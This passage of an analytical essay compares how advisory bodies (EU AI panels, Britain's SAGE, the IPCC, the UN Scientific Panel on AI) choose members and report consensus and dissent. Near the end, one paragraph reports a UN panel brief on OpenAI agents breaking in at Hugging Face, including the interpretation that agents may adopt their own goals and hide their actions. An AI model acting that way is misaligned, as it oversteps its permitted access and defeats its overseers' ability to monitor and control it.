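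A count of members may not predict the Council's advice very well, because subcommittees do most of the work and staff at a federally funded research institute largely prepare the reports.

### The EU's scientific panel

For the AI Act, the EU separated experts from interested parties. The law provides for a scientific panel to advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI, the kind of model behind chatbots, and to alert them to systemic risks. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* sets out the selection rules:

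- The panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.
- Each EU member state and each partner country in the European Free Trade Association or European Economic Area has between one and three experts.
- At least 80% of the members come from those countries.
- The selection must ensure a fair balance of men and women.

Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that their declarations of interest are public. The employment and contract rule restricts membership by sector, as does Tegmark's proposal to leave safety judgements to experts with no money at stake. The panel has quotas for nationality and sex. It reserves no seat for a lawyer, an economist or a computer scientist, although the Commission sought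 particular kinds of expertise in its call for candidates.

The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. In *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), it says their experience covers frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, but not how many members work in each area. The country rules do not prevent members from sharing an institution. Five of the 60 are current or former researchers at one Cambridge research centre, according to the University of Cambridge. That is only 8% of the panel, but people who have worked together are more likely to share assumptions.

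Companies have seats on a separate Advisory Forum, whose 174 members come from academia, civil society and industry, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules* (2026). This separation makes it easier to tell whether advice reflects expert judgement or a compromise between interest groups, which was unclear in 2019.

### Britain's scientific advisers during Covid-19

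The fullest evidence on how a board's mix of disciplines affects its advice comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed. A public inquiry later questioned many of them under oath. In *Core decision-making and political governance*, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), concluded that SAGE had worked well and given high-quality advice, but she criticised how it chose its members and recorded their views.

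Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, worked with SAGE's secretariat to choose the group's first participants. Both are doctors, and they looked for people in the fields closest to the immediate questions, including modellers who had worked on earlier epidemics such as Ebola. Vallance accepted that there was a tendency to appoint experts who were already "known" and that this put diversity at risk. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science subgroup, said there had been no time or money to search more widely.

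Accounts differ on how broad SAGE's membership was. *Bespoke science*, a 2025 paper on pandemic committees, describes a narrow membership drawn from epidemiology, public health and medicine, with a few statisticians and biologists. Hallett lists behavioural science among the disciplines present early on. According to *The Role of Scientific Expertise in COVID-19 Policy-making*, modellers and epidemiologists dominated at first, and the membership widened later. None of the three describes a significant role for economists.

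SAGE lacked economists mainly because its remit excluded the economic effects of the virus and of lockdowns. The government left those to the Treasury, which had no ready-made model of a pandemic and never estimated the loss of jobs or output from a lockdown, or the losses from not having one. Officials discussed an economic version of SAGE in June 2020 but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had the necessary skills. In October 2020 the prime minister, Boris Johnson, was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Hallett found that officials' confidence in the Treasury was misplaced, and the Treasury conceded that it should have consulted outside experts more.

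Ministers therefore had detailed advice from some disciplines but little from economics. They could not have learned what economists agreed on, because no institution had asked a group of economists. Better recruitment to SAGE would not have solved this unless the government had also widened SAGE's remit or set up a second group.

#### One agreed view

SAGE presented its advice as a consensus statement in its minutes, as a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended. The minutes left out minority opinions and only occasionally stated how confident the group was. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist in the modelling subgroup, argued that SAGE emphasised consensus too much and so gave ministers too few options, though he told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that he had never attended SAGE. Modellers often settled their common position in the subgroup before SAGE discussed it, according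 to a participant's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). A dissenting modeller's view could therefore be left out before the main committee met.

Another member of the subgroup, Leon Danon, said that modellers from two institutions, Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had dominated it and made its advice less robust. His objection was about the mix of institutions within one discipline, and close colleagues are likely to share errors. The subgroup did compare models from several universities, including Warwick and Exeter. That would have exposed some errors, but not any assumptions that all the teams shared.

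Several senior advisers defended the system. Whitty said SAGE gave a central view of the science, with the spread of opinion around it where necessary, and a consensus only where scientists really agreed. He called the thin minutes a "potential weakness" but said he and Vallance described the range of opinion to the prime minister in person. Jonathan Van-Tam, one of Whitty's deputies, argued that ministers given several conflicting opinions would have asked which one to believe and ended up relying on one person. In a closing statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the Government Office for Science attributed many criticisms of SAGE to misunderstandings of its role.

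Hallett largely agreed with the defenders. She judged the consensus approach effective on balance and thought that recording every opinion would have been unrealistic in a crisis. But she recommended that future minutes state the group's level of confidence and explain the main uncertainties. She also wanted a standing register of experts, refreshed through open applications. Whitty's briefings could correct the impression only for people who attended or received a good account of them, and everyone else had only the minutes.

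Ministers further simplified the scientific debate in public. At 15 of 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020, they used some version of the phrase "following the science". Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions and failed to convey the debate among scientists. Vallance said it was not a good choice of words, and Whitty called it potentially misleading. Robin Swann, Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that scientists gave advice and politicians then decided. SAGE published no minutes until the end of May 2020, so outside scientists could not check before then which science ministers were following.

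Ministers also often mistook modellers' scenarios, which show what might happen under stated assumptions, for forecasts. In the autumn of 2020, the government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers when events turned out differently.

#### How much the mix mattered

Hallett found that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier. Modelling suggests this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England in the first wave. She attributed the delay mainly to a lack of urgency in government, and her findings do not show that a different mix of scientists would have avoided it.

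*Bespoke science* reports that staff from the prime minister's office regularly attended SAGE from 20 February 2020. Hallett describes officials at SAGE as observers who could ask questions but did not join the debate. The modeller John Edmunds said that his subgroup was slow to study lockdowns in detail because its members did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. His account suggests that scientists narrowed their own work by guessing what ministers would accept, which rules about attendance would not have prevented.

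In *Scientific Advice at a Time of Emergency. SAGE and Covid‐19*, Freedman (2020) saw a different failure, in which the early advice went unchallenged because it suited the government. On that view, a wider committee would have helped only if some members had given advice the government did not want.

Germany chose similar disciplines to Britain. *There Is No One Truth*, a study of six German Covid-19 committees, found that academics, particularly from biomedicine, dominated the committees and that some disciplines dominated discussion. Some members responded by telling policymakers explicitly where the scientists disagreed.

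### Separating discipline from employer and politics

None of these cases compares two boards whose members have the same kinds of employer but different training, so none cleanly tests the effect of discipline. The two Trump councils come closest to testing the effect of employer, because the same president appointed the same number of people to each, and the number of academics fell from seven to one. The president's party cannot explain that change. It is consistent with him wanting to hear from different people, but nobody has compared the two councils' advice on the same question.

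SAGE gives the strongest evidence that experts' disciplines matter in their own right. Most of its members worked for universities or public bodies and had no company to protect, yet ministers still got much fuller advice on infections than on jobs. Discipline affected which questions received a careful answer. The EU group, by contrast, considered the question of prohibitions from the start, but members with commercial interests pressed for softer answers. Adding an economist would not have removed that pressure, just as banning company employees would not have improved SAGE's advice on jobs.

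The EU's new arrangement may allow a better comparison. If the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum answer the same question about a model's risks, the difference between their answers will show roughly what changes when companies have seats. To show whether academic discipline also affects the answers, the Commission would have to publish what the panel's 60 experts trained in and record how each answered before they agreed on a text.

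## How the IPCC turns many authors into one statement

Britain's SAGE gave ministers one agreed view and rarely stated how confident it was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also produces one agreed text, but it follows written rules, uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, and requires its member governments as well as scientists to accept the wording. Working Group I assesses the physical science of climate change, Working Group II assesses its effects and how people can adapt, and Working Group III assesses ways to limit it.

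The 2007 assessment took six years and involved more than 450 lead authors, 800 contributing authors and 2,500 expert reviewers, according to IPCC publicity in Hulme, *Scientific Consensus-seeking*. The Summary for Policymakers is the part most likely to reach a minister. In the synthesis report, which combines the three groups' findings, this summary should be only 5 to 10 pages long.

Agreement on a sentence in the summary means that no government still objects to it and that its authors can accept it, but does not show how many people hold the view it states.

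### Who sets the outline and picks the authors

An IPCC report starts with a scoping meeting, where participants draft an outline. Under IPCC (2013) procedures, governments, observer organisations and each working group's bureau (its elected officers) nominate people to attend. The bureau chooses among the nominees and should consider the range of views as well as region, gender and previous IPCC experience. The assembled governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree its outline.

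Governments can narrow the range of views at this stage by keeping a subject out of the chapter headings. Drawing on her observation of IPCC meetings between 2014 and 2022, De Pryck reports in *Governmental Approval* that oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed the term "fossil fuel" to divert attention from the main causes of climate change. Governments can also widen the range by asking for topics that scientists had not proposed. Authors have considerable freedom within each heading, but the headings largely determine which kinds of expert the report will need.

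Governments, observer organisations and the bureaux next draw up lists of possible authors. The bureau selects from these lists but may add other experts it knows through their publications, so a government cannot exclude someone just by not nominating them. The chosen team should reflect the range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views and normally include at least two people from developing countries. The bureau must report how far it met these aims.

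The authors' disciplines are hard to check from what the IPCC publishes. When it announced 278 experts for Working Group III's part of the sixth assessment, it reported that they came from 65 countries, 47% were new to the process and 29% were women, but it gave no breakdown by field. The authors can then recruit contributing authors, which may bring in missing expertise or just more of their own colleagues.

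### Drafts and reviews

The IPCC's rules protect minority views more explicitly than SAGE's practice did. Lead authors must identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, and record valid views that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. Experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who take no part in writing it and check that the authors have considered the comments and described genuine controversies. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so an outsider can find out what a reviewer objected to and why the text did not change.

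Review is therefore the best opportunity for an expert outside the author team to widen the range of views. But the lead authors keep control of the text and judge whether a dissenting view has "significant" support. They must also prioritise peer-reviewed work, which favours fields that publish mainly in journals. Petersen (2022), in *Disciplines*, writes that the focus on peer review has devalued the knowledge of engineers, practitioners and Indigenous peoples.

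Authors may also anticipate governments' reactions. De Pryck describes them using government comments to work out which statements might cross a "red line", which can lead them to censor themselves. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that ties between authors and governments of the same nationality can bias a report, and they test this using government comments on Working Group III's most recent summary.

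### Line-by-line approval

Governments *accept* the long chapters as a whole, meaning they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but don't debate each sentence. They *approve* the Summary for Policymakers line by line, which usually takes a week. Delegates propose changes, and the authors say whether the evidence supports them.

If a few delegations still object, they meet the authors in an informal "huddle". Harder disputes go to a contact group co-chaired by delegates from a developed and a developing country. Delegates can accept new wording, note a disagreement in the document or the minutes, or delete the passage. De Pryck writes that a sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. The finished summary does not show the disagreements behind it. The procedures also allow formal minority reports, but Hulme notes that governments and authors rarely use them.

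Authors also have some power during approval, because changing a sentence without their consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. When governments were approving the fifth assessment's synthesis report, they nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that the delegates became more cooperative once authors threatened to resign.

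For the same assessment's summary on limiting emissions, governments fought over a graph of emissions by country income group and a paragraph on whether the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Both were relevant to the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Some frustrated authors said the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. But De Pryck found that most government comments made the summary clearer.

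These fights mainly affect the summary. The authors remain responsible for the chapters, although they may have to edit them after acceptance to match the summary. Someone who reads only the summary will miss more than someone who reads the chapters.

### Which disciplines the reports draw on

The most detailed counts of IPCC references cover the third assessment, published in 2001. *Gray Literature in the IPCC TAR* (Bjurström, 2010) classified its 14,000 references and found that only 12% came from the social sciences. Journal articles made up 84% of the references in Working Group I but 36% in Working Group III, which relied more on books and official reports. Six of the 1,100 journals cited supplied a third of the journal references.

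These figures measure the discipline of the literature, not the authors' training. The fuller study by Bjurström and Polk (2011), *Physical and economic bias in climate change research*, found that the natural sciences, especially the earth sciences, dominated. The review *Climate change research and the search for solutions* quotes their description of the IPCC as a "loose cooperation between disciplines with limited integration".

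*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, by Corbera and colleagues, traces where the researchers who wrote the fifth assessment's volume on limiting emissions had trained and worked, and which of them had published together. Many had trained at American and British institutions, and a small group wrote together regularly. Economists, engineers and natural scientists were central, and scholars from the humanities hardly took part. A team can therefore satisfy the IPCC's rule on geographical balance even though its members had much of the same training and probably make some of the same errors.

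The clearest evidence that one approach has more weight than others concerns integrated assessment models, computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and climate to work out how emissions might fall. In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) found that research using these models peaked in the fifth assessment, and that its share of the summaries for policymakers was about three times its share of the full reports (an over-representation of 200%).

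This approach affects which policies look feasible. Petersen links the models' prominence to how heavily IPCC pathways rely on growing crops for energy and burying the resulting carbon dioxide. The models take little account of how such plantations would affect food supply or human rights.

Who leads the authors may also matter more than how many come from each discipline. Chapter 3 of Working Group III's sixth-assessment report had lead authors from several disciplines. According to *Blurred boundaries at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, a hostile 2025 critique, both coordinating lead authors were senior members of the modellers' consortium. The critique interprets published review comments by one of the working group's vice-chairs as showing that the chapter made too little use of its other authors.

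Whether other disciplines have been crowded out depends on what the assessments are compared with. *A topography of climate change research* compared recent assessments with the whole literature on climate change and found that they over-represented the social sciences and under-represented engineering and agriculture. This suggests that the assessments contain little social science mainly because there is little social science research on climate change. Bjurström also thought that social scientists working on climate lacked funds.

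However, the IPCC influences what researchers study, so the literature is not an independent baseline. Petersen describes authors who identify gaps in an assessment and then do the research to fill them, and a sharp rise in modelling papers before each new round of reports. It is therefore harder to argue that natural science has pushed social science out of the chapters than that modelling, which is closely tied to economics, has had too large a place in the summaries. *Climate change research and the search for solutions* also describes a more even mix of disciplines among authors by the sixth assessment.

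### Confidence and likelihood

IPCC authors describe uncertainty with two scales. The first is *confidence*, which combines the strength of the evidence (limited, medium or robust) with the degree of agreement (low, medium or high). Robust evidence that points the same way gives high or very high confidence, while thin or conflicting evidence gives low or very low confidence. Agreement here mainly means agreement in the scientific literature. If one discipline produces most of the literature on a question, its shared assumptions can raise the stated confidence.

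The second scale is *likelihood*, which attaches words to probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a result that is "likely" could have a probability of 70% or 95%. The meaning of the probability is also unclear. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate it with two kinds of statistics, one that treats probability as a long-run frequency and one that treats it as a degree of belief. He concludes that the terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to whichever method the authors used.

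Readers often misunderstand the IPCC's probability terms. Budescu, Por and colleagues tested members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. Participants interpreted both high and low probabilities as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of about 10,000 participants interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when the numbers were given as well. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, by Budescu, Broomell and Por, reports an earlier experiment in which readers' interpretations differed from the official meanings even when they had the IPCC's guidelines.

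This error weakens perceived consensus, because a finding that scientists consider very likely will sound more open to doubt than it is, even if the panel that wrote it was perfectly balanced. The participants were lay people. Officials who use the reports regularly may do better, but many legislators read them no more often than the public does. Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors put numerical ranges beside the words and keep those ranges from overlapping. "Likely" might then mean 60–85%, and authors could give a narrower range, such as 65–75%, if the data allowed.

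### The 2007 sea-level range

Agreement can also mislead when it leaves out the extremes. Working Group I's 2007 summary projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, depending on emissions. In RealClimate's (2007) breakdown of the central estimate for the warmest scenario, expanding seawater added 28 cm and melting glaciers added 12 cm, while the ice sheets subtracted 3 cm because extra snow in Antarctica outweighed losses in Greenland.

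Those parts add up to 37 cm. Faster flow of ice from the ice sheets into the sea could add more, but scientists could not yet model it properly. It had added between 0 and 0.7 mm a year from 1993 to 2003, and the projection assumed that it would continue at the same rate, which adds at most 7 cm in a century.

Petersen, who attended the approval session as a Dutch government delegate, published his diary of it. He learned from two of the authors that accelerated melting could raise the sea by more than a metre, but that nobody could assign a probability to this. He wanted the summary to give readers some idea of the maximum. The authors proposed a sentence saying they could not give an upper limit, and every delegation accepted it. The summary also said that if ice flow increased in line with temperature, the top of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm.

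Later that year, in *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that emphasizing consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that the numbers for these outcomes then become fixed in policymakers' minds, although more extreme possibilities may matter most to them. They thought that, with the basic science established, governments needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than another consensus.

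The method of agreement can produce this effect. Suppose, for example, that one expert thinks a rise of 20 to 60 cm is possible and another thinks 40 to 150 cm is possible. A text limited to what both accept would give 40 to 60 cm, while one covering everything either considers possible would give 20 to 150 cm. Hulme describes a long-running ambiguity about which of the two an IPCC consensus is meant to be.

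Scientists' habits may push in the same direction. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists demand stronger evidence for alarming conclusions than for unsurprising ones, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". Fear of being called alarmist may add to it. Hansen (2007) also suspected a funding incentive, because he thought scientists who urged caution about the ice sheets had been more successful at getting research funds.

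Brysse and colleagues collected suggestive evidence. The 2001 assessment projected a sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic summer ice shrank faster than any of the 2007 assessment's models had simulated. None of the projections included the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

Other comparisons were less one-sided. The 1990 report overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and the IPCC's 2007 statement on hurricanes was slightly stronger than a later one by a group of ten specialists. Several of the studies used overlapping data on a few variables over short periods. They show that some projections were too low, but not that a professional habit caused this, since models that lacked a relevant process would also give low results. Harvard researcher Alexis Berg took part in Science Feedback's review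 of a newspaper essay that accused climate scientists of badly underestimating change. Berg replied that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s, which could be true even if projections of particular quantities, such as sea level, were wrong.

The IPCC's defenders rejected the criticism in a letter to *Science*, excerpted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). The letter called several of Oppenheimer and colleagues' statements misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led Working Group I to understate the risk. The 2007 text partly supports the letter, because it warned readers that it gave no upper limit. But the largest figure in the table was 59 cm, and readers could easily forget a warning that came without a number.

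Petersen's account also complicates the idea that governments watered down the science, because a government delegate asked for a higher figure and scientists declined to supply one. He attributes the omission partly to a ranking that placed models of physical processes above observations of the past, including evidence that seas had once risen by several metres in a century. Other researchers found that reorganising the chapters had given sea-level modellers the central role and made it harder to include an upper estimate. So the choice of discipline may have mattered as much as the search for agreement. If specialists in ancient climates had led the chapter, they might have reached an equally firm consensus on a wider range.

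### Changes since 2007 and the value of government approval

The IPCC says that in October 2010 it adopted most of the recommendations from an outside review by the InterAcademy Council. In November 2011 it amended its rules on review and approval sessions (IPCC 2011). In its guidance for the sixth assessment, the IPCC asked chapter teams to seek the "full range of views", though Hulme notes that it did not explain how.

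In 2021 Working Group I also changed how it reported sea level, giving 2 metres as a plausible upper estimate for 2100, well above its "likely" range. The separate figure is useful because a "likely" range can leave up to a third of the probability outside it. Petersen points out that the IPCC took six assessments and more than 30 years to include such a figure.

Hulme suggests that the IPCC could have asked the sea-level experts for their individual judgements, which would have made their disagreement visible. Others have proposed voting or routine minority reports, arguing that a court's ruling carries authority even when the judges disagree. Supporters of consensus fear that visible dissent would weaken the IPCC's authority, since many critics treat a single dissenter as proof that the science is unsettled.

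A minister may find it harder to dismiss an IPCC summary than a survey of scientists, because the minister's own officials approved the summary. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their own governments had approved the 2007 report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Countries are not supposed to reopen the approved findings in climate negotiations, and campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits.

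That commitment has limits. After the IPCC approved its 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next UN climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed a decision to "welcome" the report.

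## How international AI assessments report agreement and dissent

Two international groups review AI research much as the IPCC reviews climate research. The United Nations General Assembly appointed the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a standing group of 40 experts, in February 2026. A large team chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but they do not approve either group's reports this way, so the writers can decide how to present disagreement.

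### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific "consensus and disagreements" without prescribing policy.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the unpaid posts, so about one applicant in 65 got a seat. The International Telecommunication Union, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General*. Guterres then proposed 40 names. According to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, the criteria were expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with some weight given to governments' nominations. No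 country could have more than two members. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against (Desmarais, 2026).

None of these criteria reserves seats for a discipline, but members can be counted by discipline using the short biographies in the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*. In the table below, a person's discipline is the field in which their biography shows they trained or made a career. A joint post in computing and another field counts as computing.

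| Discipline | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science, AI or data science | 32 |
| Physics | 2 |
| Medicine | 1 |
| Economics | 1 |
| Philosophy | 1 |
| Children's rights and digital media | 1 |
| Journalism | 1 |
| AI governance, with no discipline named | 1 |

Four in five of the panel's members come from computing, and reclassifying the borderline cases would change the count by only two or three. Maria Ressa, the journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told the General Assembly that it included "physicists, philosophers, computer scientists, journalists, doctors, lawyers, economists", according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Most of those professions have only one member each. No biography describes a member as a lawyer, though the biographies are only two or three sentences long and may omit a law degree.

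Whether 32 computer scientists out of 40 is too many depends on whom the panel is meant to represent. That share would be unremarkable for people who build and study AI systems, but high for everyone who studies AI's effects on jobs, politics and children. The panel is also somewhat more varied than the label suggests, since several of the computer scientists work on AI's effects on society.

A second count groups members by the sector of their main job. Andrei Neznamov, who has posts at a research institute and at the Russian bank Sberbank, falls under companies.

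| Sector | Members |
|---|---|
| University | 26 |
| Company | 7 |
| Public research body or programme | 3 |
| News organisation | 1 |
| Non-profit | 1 |
| Not stated | 2 |

Four of the UN panel's seven company members work for American technology firms (Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce). Companies have a much smaller share of the panel than of the European Commission's 2019 expert group, where firms and trade associations held close to half the seats. The UN panel's imbalance is therefore mainly in its members' disciplines.

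### What the panel means by "broad consensus"

The report opens with a disclaimer that it represents "a broad consensus among its members" and that nobody "is expected to endorse every single point". The members then affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" is presumably a mistake for "unanimous". The disclaimer doesn't specify a threshold for broad consensus. If 57% is enough, as it was for Field, a sentence could be included with the support of 23 of the 40 members.

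The disclaimer also describes agreement among a different group, the 40 people who wrote the text, whereas the mandate concerns agreement and disagreement among scientists internationally. The wider field might be divided over a sentence that all 40 accept, or largely support one that half of them reject.

Bengio told the General Assembly how the panel drafted its text. The panel set up seven working groups, and members ranked the groups and joined those where they thought they could contribute most. Everyone could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent decisions about the text. He did not describe a rule for settling disagreements that remained after these steps.

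The panel also chose the seven themes itself. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) had suggested fixing four groups in advance, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access, and sustainable development. Letting the experts choose kept governments from narrowing the subject through the outline, as some have tried to do at the IPCC, but it also let a panel drawn mostly from one discipline decide which questions mattered.

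The co-chairs have openly acknowledged that reaching agreement required compromise. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments would get "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". At the launch on 1 July she called the contents "the minimum we all agree on", according to UN Transcripts. She also said that agreement between nationalities had come easily, and that bringing together brilliant people makes "disagreement more precise".

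These descriptions do not fit together well. If every sentence had to satisfy all 40 members, the report is a minimum, and a single objector could remove a finding that the other 39 accepted. If "broad" agreement was enough, the report is not a minimum, because some sentences go further than some members would. A reader cannot tell which rule applied. Calling the report "the floor of our concern" also assumes that the dropped claims were the more alarming ones. Requiring everyone's agreement removes unusually reassuring claims too, and some members may have thought the published text too worried.

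### Disagreements that the report records

The panel records more disagreement about economics than about anything else, although only one biography mentions work as an economist. The forecasts in its economics section differ by a factor of ten or more. One estimate is that AI will add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Another is that GDP will be 5 to 7% higher over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In a closing list of evidence gaps, the panel attributes these differences to varying assumptions about how fast businesses will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

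The panel also reports conflicting studies of employment. In the United States, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen relative employment fall by roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, and it offers no other explanation. That reading is reasonable, but some of the contrast may come from whom the researchers studied, because the American figure covers young workers in exposed jobs.

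In a third example, the panel describes cases of AI-generated audio and coordinated online activity around several elections. It notes that some experts connect such cases with AI-enabled interference and that "others contest that characterization", but it does not identify either group or explain the objection.

Other disputes are harder to find in the report. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, though he added that there was no evidence of this. He called rapid self-improvement "just one plausible scenario" and described himself as agnostic. The panel writes in the report that progress has not slowed and that the field is moving towards agentic networks (groups of AI systems that act on their own) and "ultimately, self-improving systems". It mentions shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but not the researchers who see a plateau.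 A legislator would have got a better idea of the range of opinion from Bengio's remarks than from the section on AI science.

The report also does not describe how far experts differ on the chance of catastrophe, where Field's survey found the widest gap. The panel writes that the distance between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which an expert could accept whether they put the chance at 1% or 50%.

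A report's published text can be more accurate than its spokesperson, as it was on why economists disagree about AI. Bengio told reporters that when economists reach different conclusions about AI, it is typically because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go". A footnote in his own panel's report instead attributes most of the disagreement to differing views on how labour markets will absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The footnote concerns a large forecasting survey whose description matches the one by Karger and colleagues. It is right about the disagreement but omits that individual economists' own uncertainty mattered far more.

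The panel's separation of facts from policy is also incomplete. Bengio defended the separation at the launch, saying that when truth and preferences mix, "the truth gets distorted". Yet the section on human rights and democracy calls for an urgent shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. Ressa called this the report's "strongest directional claim". It may be good advice, but it depends on values as well as evidence, and a reader could mistake it for a scientific finding on which 40 experts agree.

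The panel's first thematic brief, on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, more carefully separates what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable systems. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), describes two interpretations of the incident. The default is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, and the graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. The press release does not give the number of members who favoured each interpretation.

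### The critics and their remedies

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) that the panel had a mandate to document disagreement but published a "smoothed broad consensus". They misquoted the panel's disclaimer as "no member endorses every point". The panel wrote that members need not endorse everything, so some may. The error does not affect their main complaint, that nobody outside the panel can see how it handled its disagreements.

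Tucker and colleagues asked why frontier AI and catastrophic risk were so prominent while harms from existing systems were covered less thoroughly, and noted that these emphases match the research interests of some prominent members. The table of contents only partly supports this. Of the eight headings in the chapter on evidence, two deal mainly with the capabilities and control of advanced systems, and four with the concentration of AI, unequal access or human rights. But Tucker and colleagues are right that the panel published no account of how it chose or ranked its topics, so readers cannot check whether a topic's prominence reflects the evidence or the members' interests.

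Tucker and colleagues' third complaint is that the panel relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or people close to them, even though it warns that companies test their own systems and choose what to share. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for this.

They propose the following changes:

- The panel should publish its method, including how it weighs evidence, what counts as consensus and what happens to minority positions.
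- It should release summaries of its meetings, the evidence people submit and its responses to expert feedback.
- Where members disagree, it should set out the competing views with the basis for each, and state its confidence on a consistent scale.
- It should publish every member's interests and each donor's contribution and conditions, and a standing committee should decide when a member must withdraw from a discussion.
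- Governments should pay into a common fund, and the panel should be separate from the UN office that runs its secretariat.

Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism comes from someone who wanted such an institution.

Publishing a threshold would be the easiest of these changes. Recording votes on every claim would be slow, because the report contains hundreds of claims and the members had about four months from their first meeting. Voting only on the "main takeaway" that opens each of the seven sections on individual domains would require 280 answers. Named votes might discourage dissent from members who work for companies or live under governments that punish it. Anonymous counts, with a short statement of the minority's reasons, would avoid most of that problem.

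The UN panel's definition of AI shows why drafts and comments are also worth publishing. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier official definitions. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives", but the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act describes systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN panel's definition describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor designers. Salvaggio thinks this wording moves attention away from the people responsible, and attributes the change to Bengio's concern with existential risk.

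Salvaggio's comparison of the wordings is sound, but the explanation is a guess. Forty people accepted the definition, and no public record shows who proposed it or whether anyone objected. Salvaggio also acknowledges that the panel elsewhere attributes harm to design and deployment decisions. Still, agreed wording can settle a disputed question without showing that there was a dispute.

#### Independence from companies, governments and donors

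Tony Oweke negotiated the panel's creation for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he reports that governments widely agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies. He doubts that they succeeded, since four of the 40 experts hold their main jobs at American ones. Four people could not outvote the others, but if the panel required everyone's agreement, each of them could have blocked a sentence, which is another reason the missing threshold matters.

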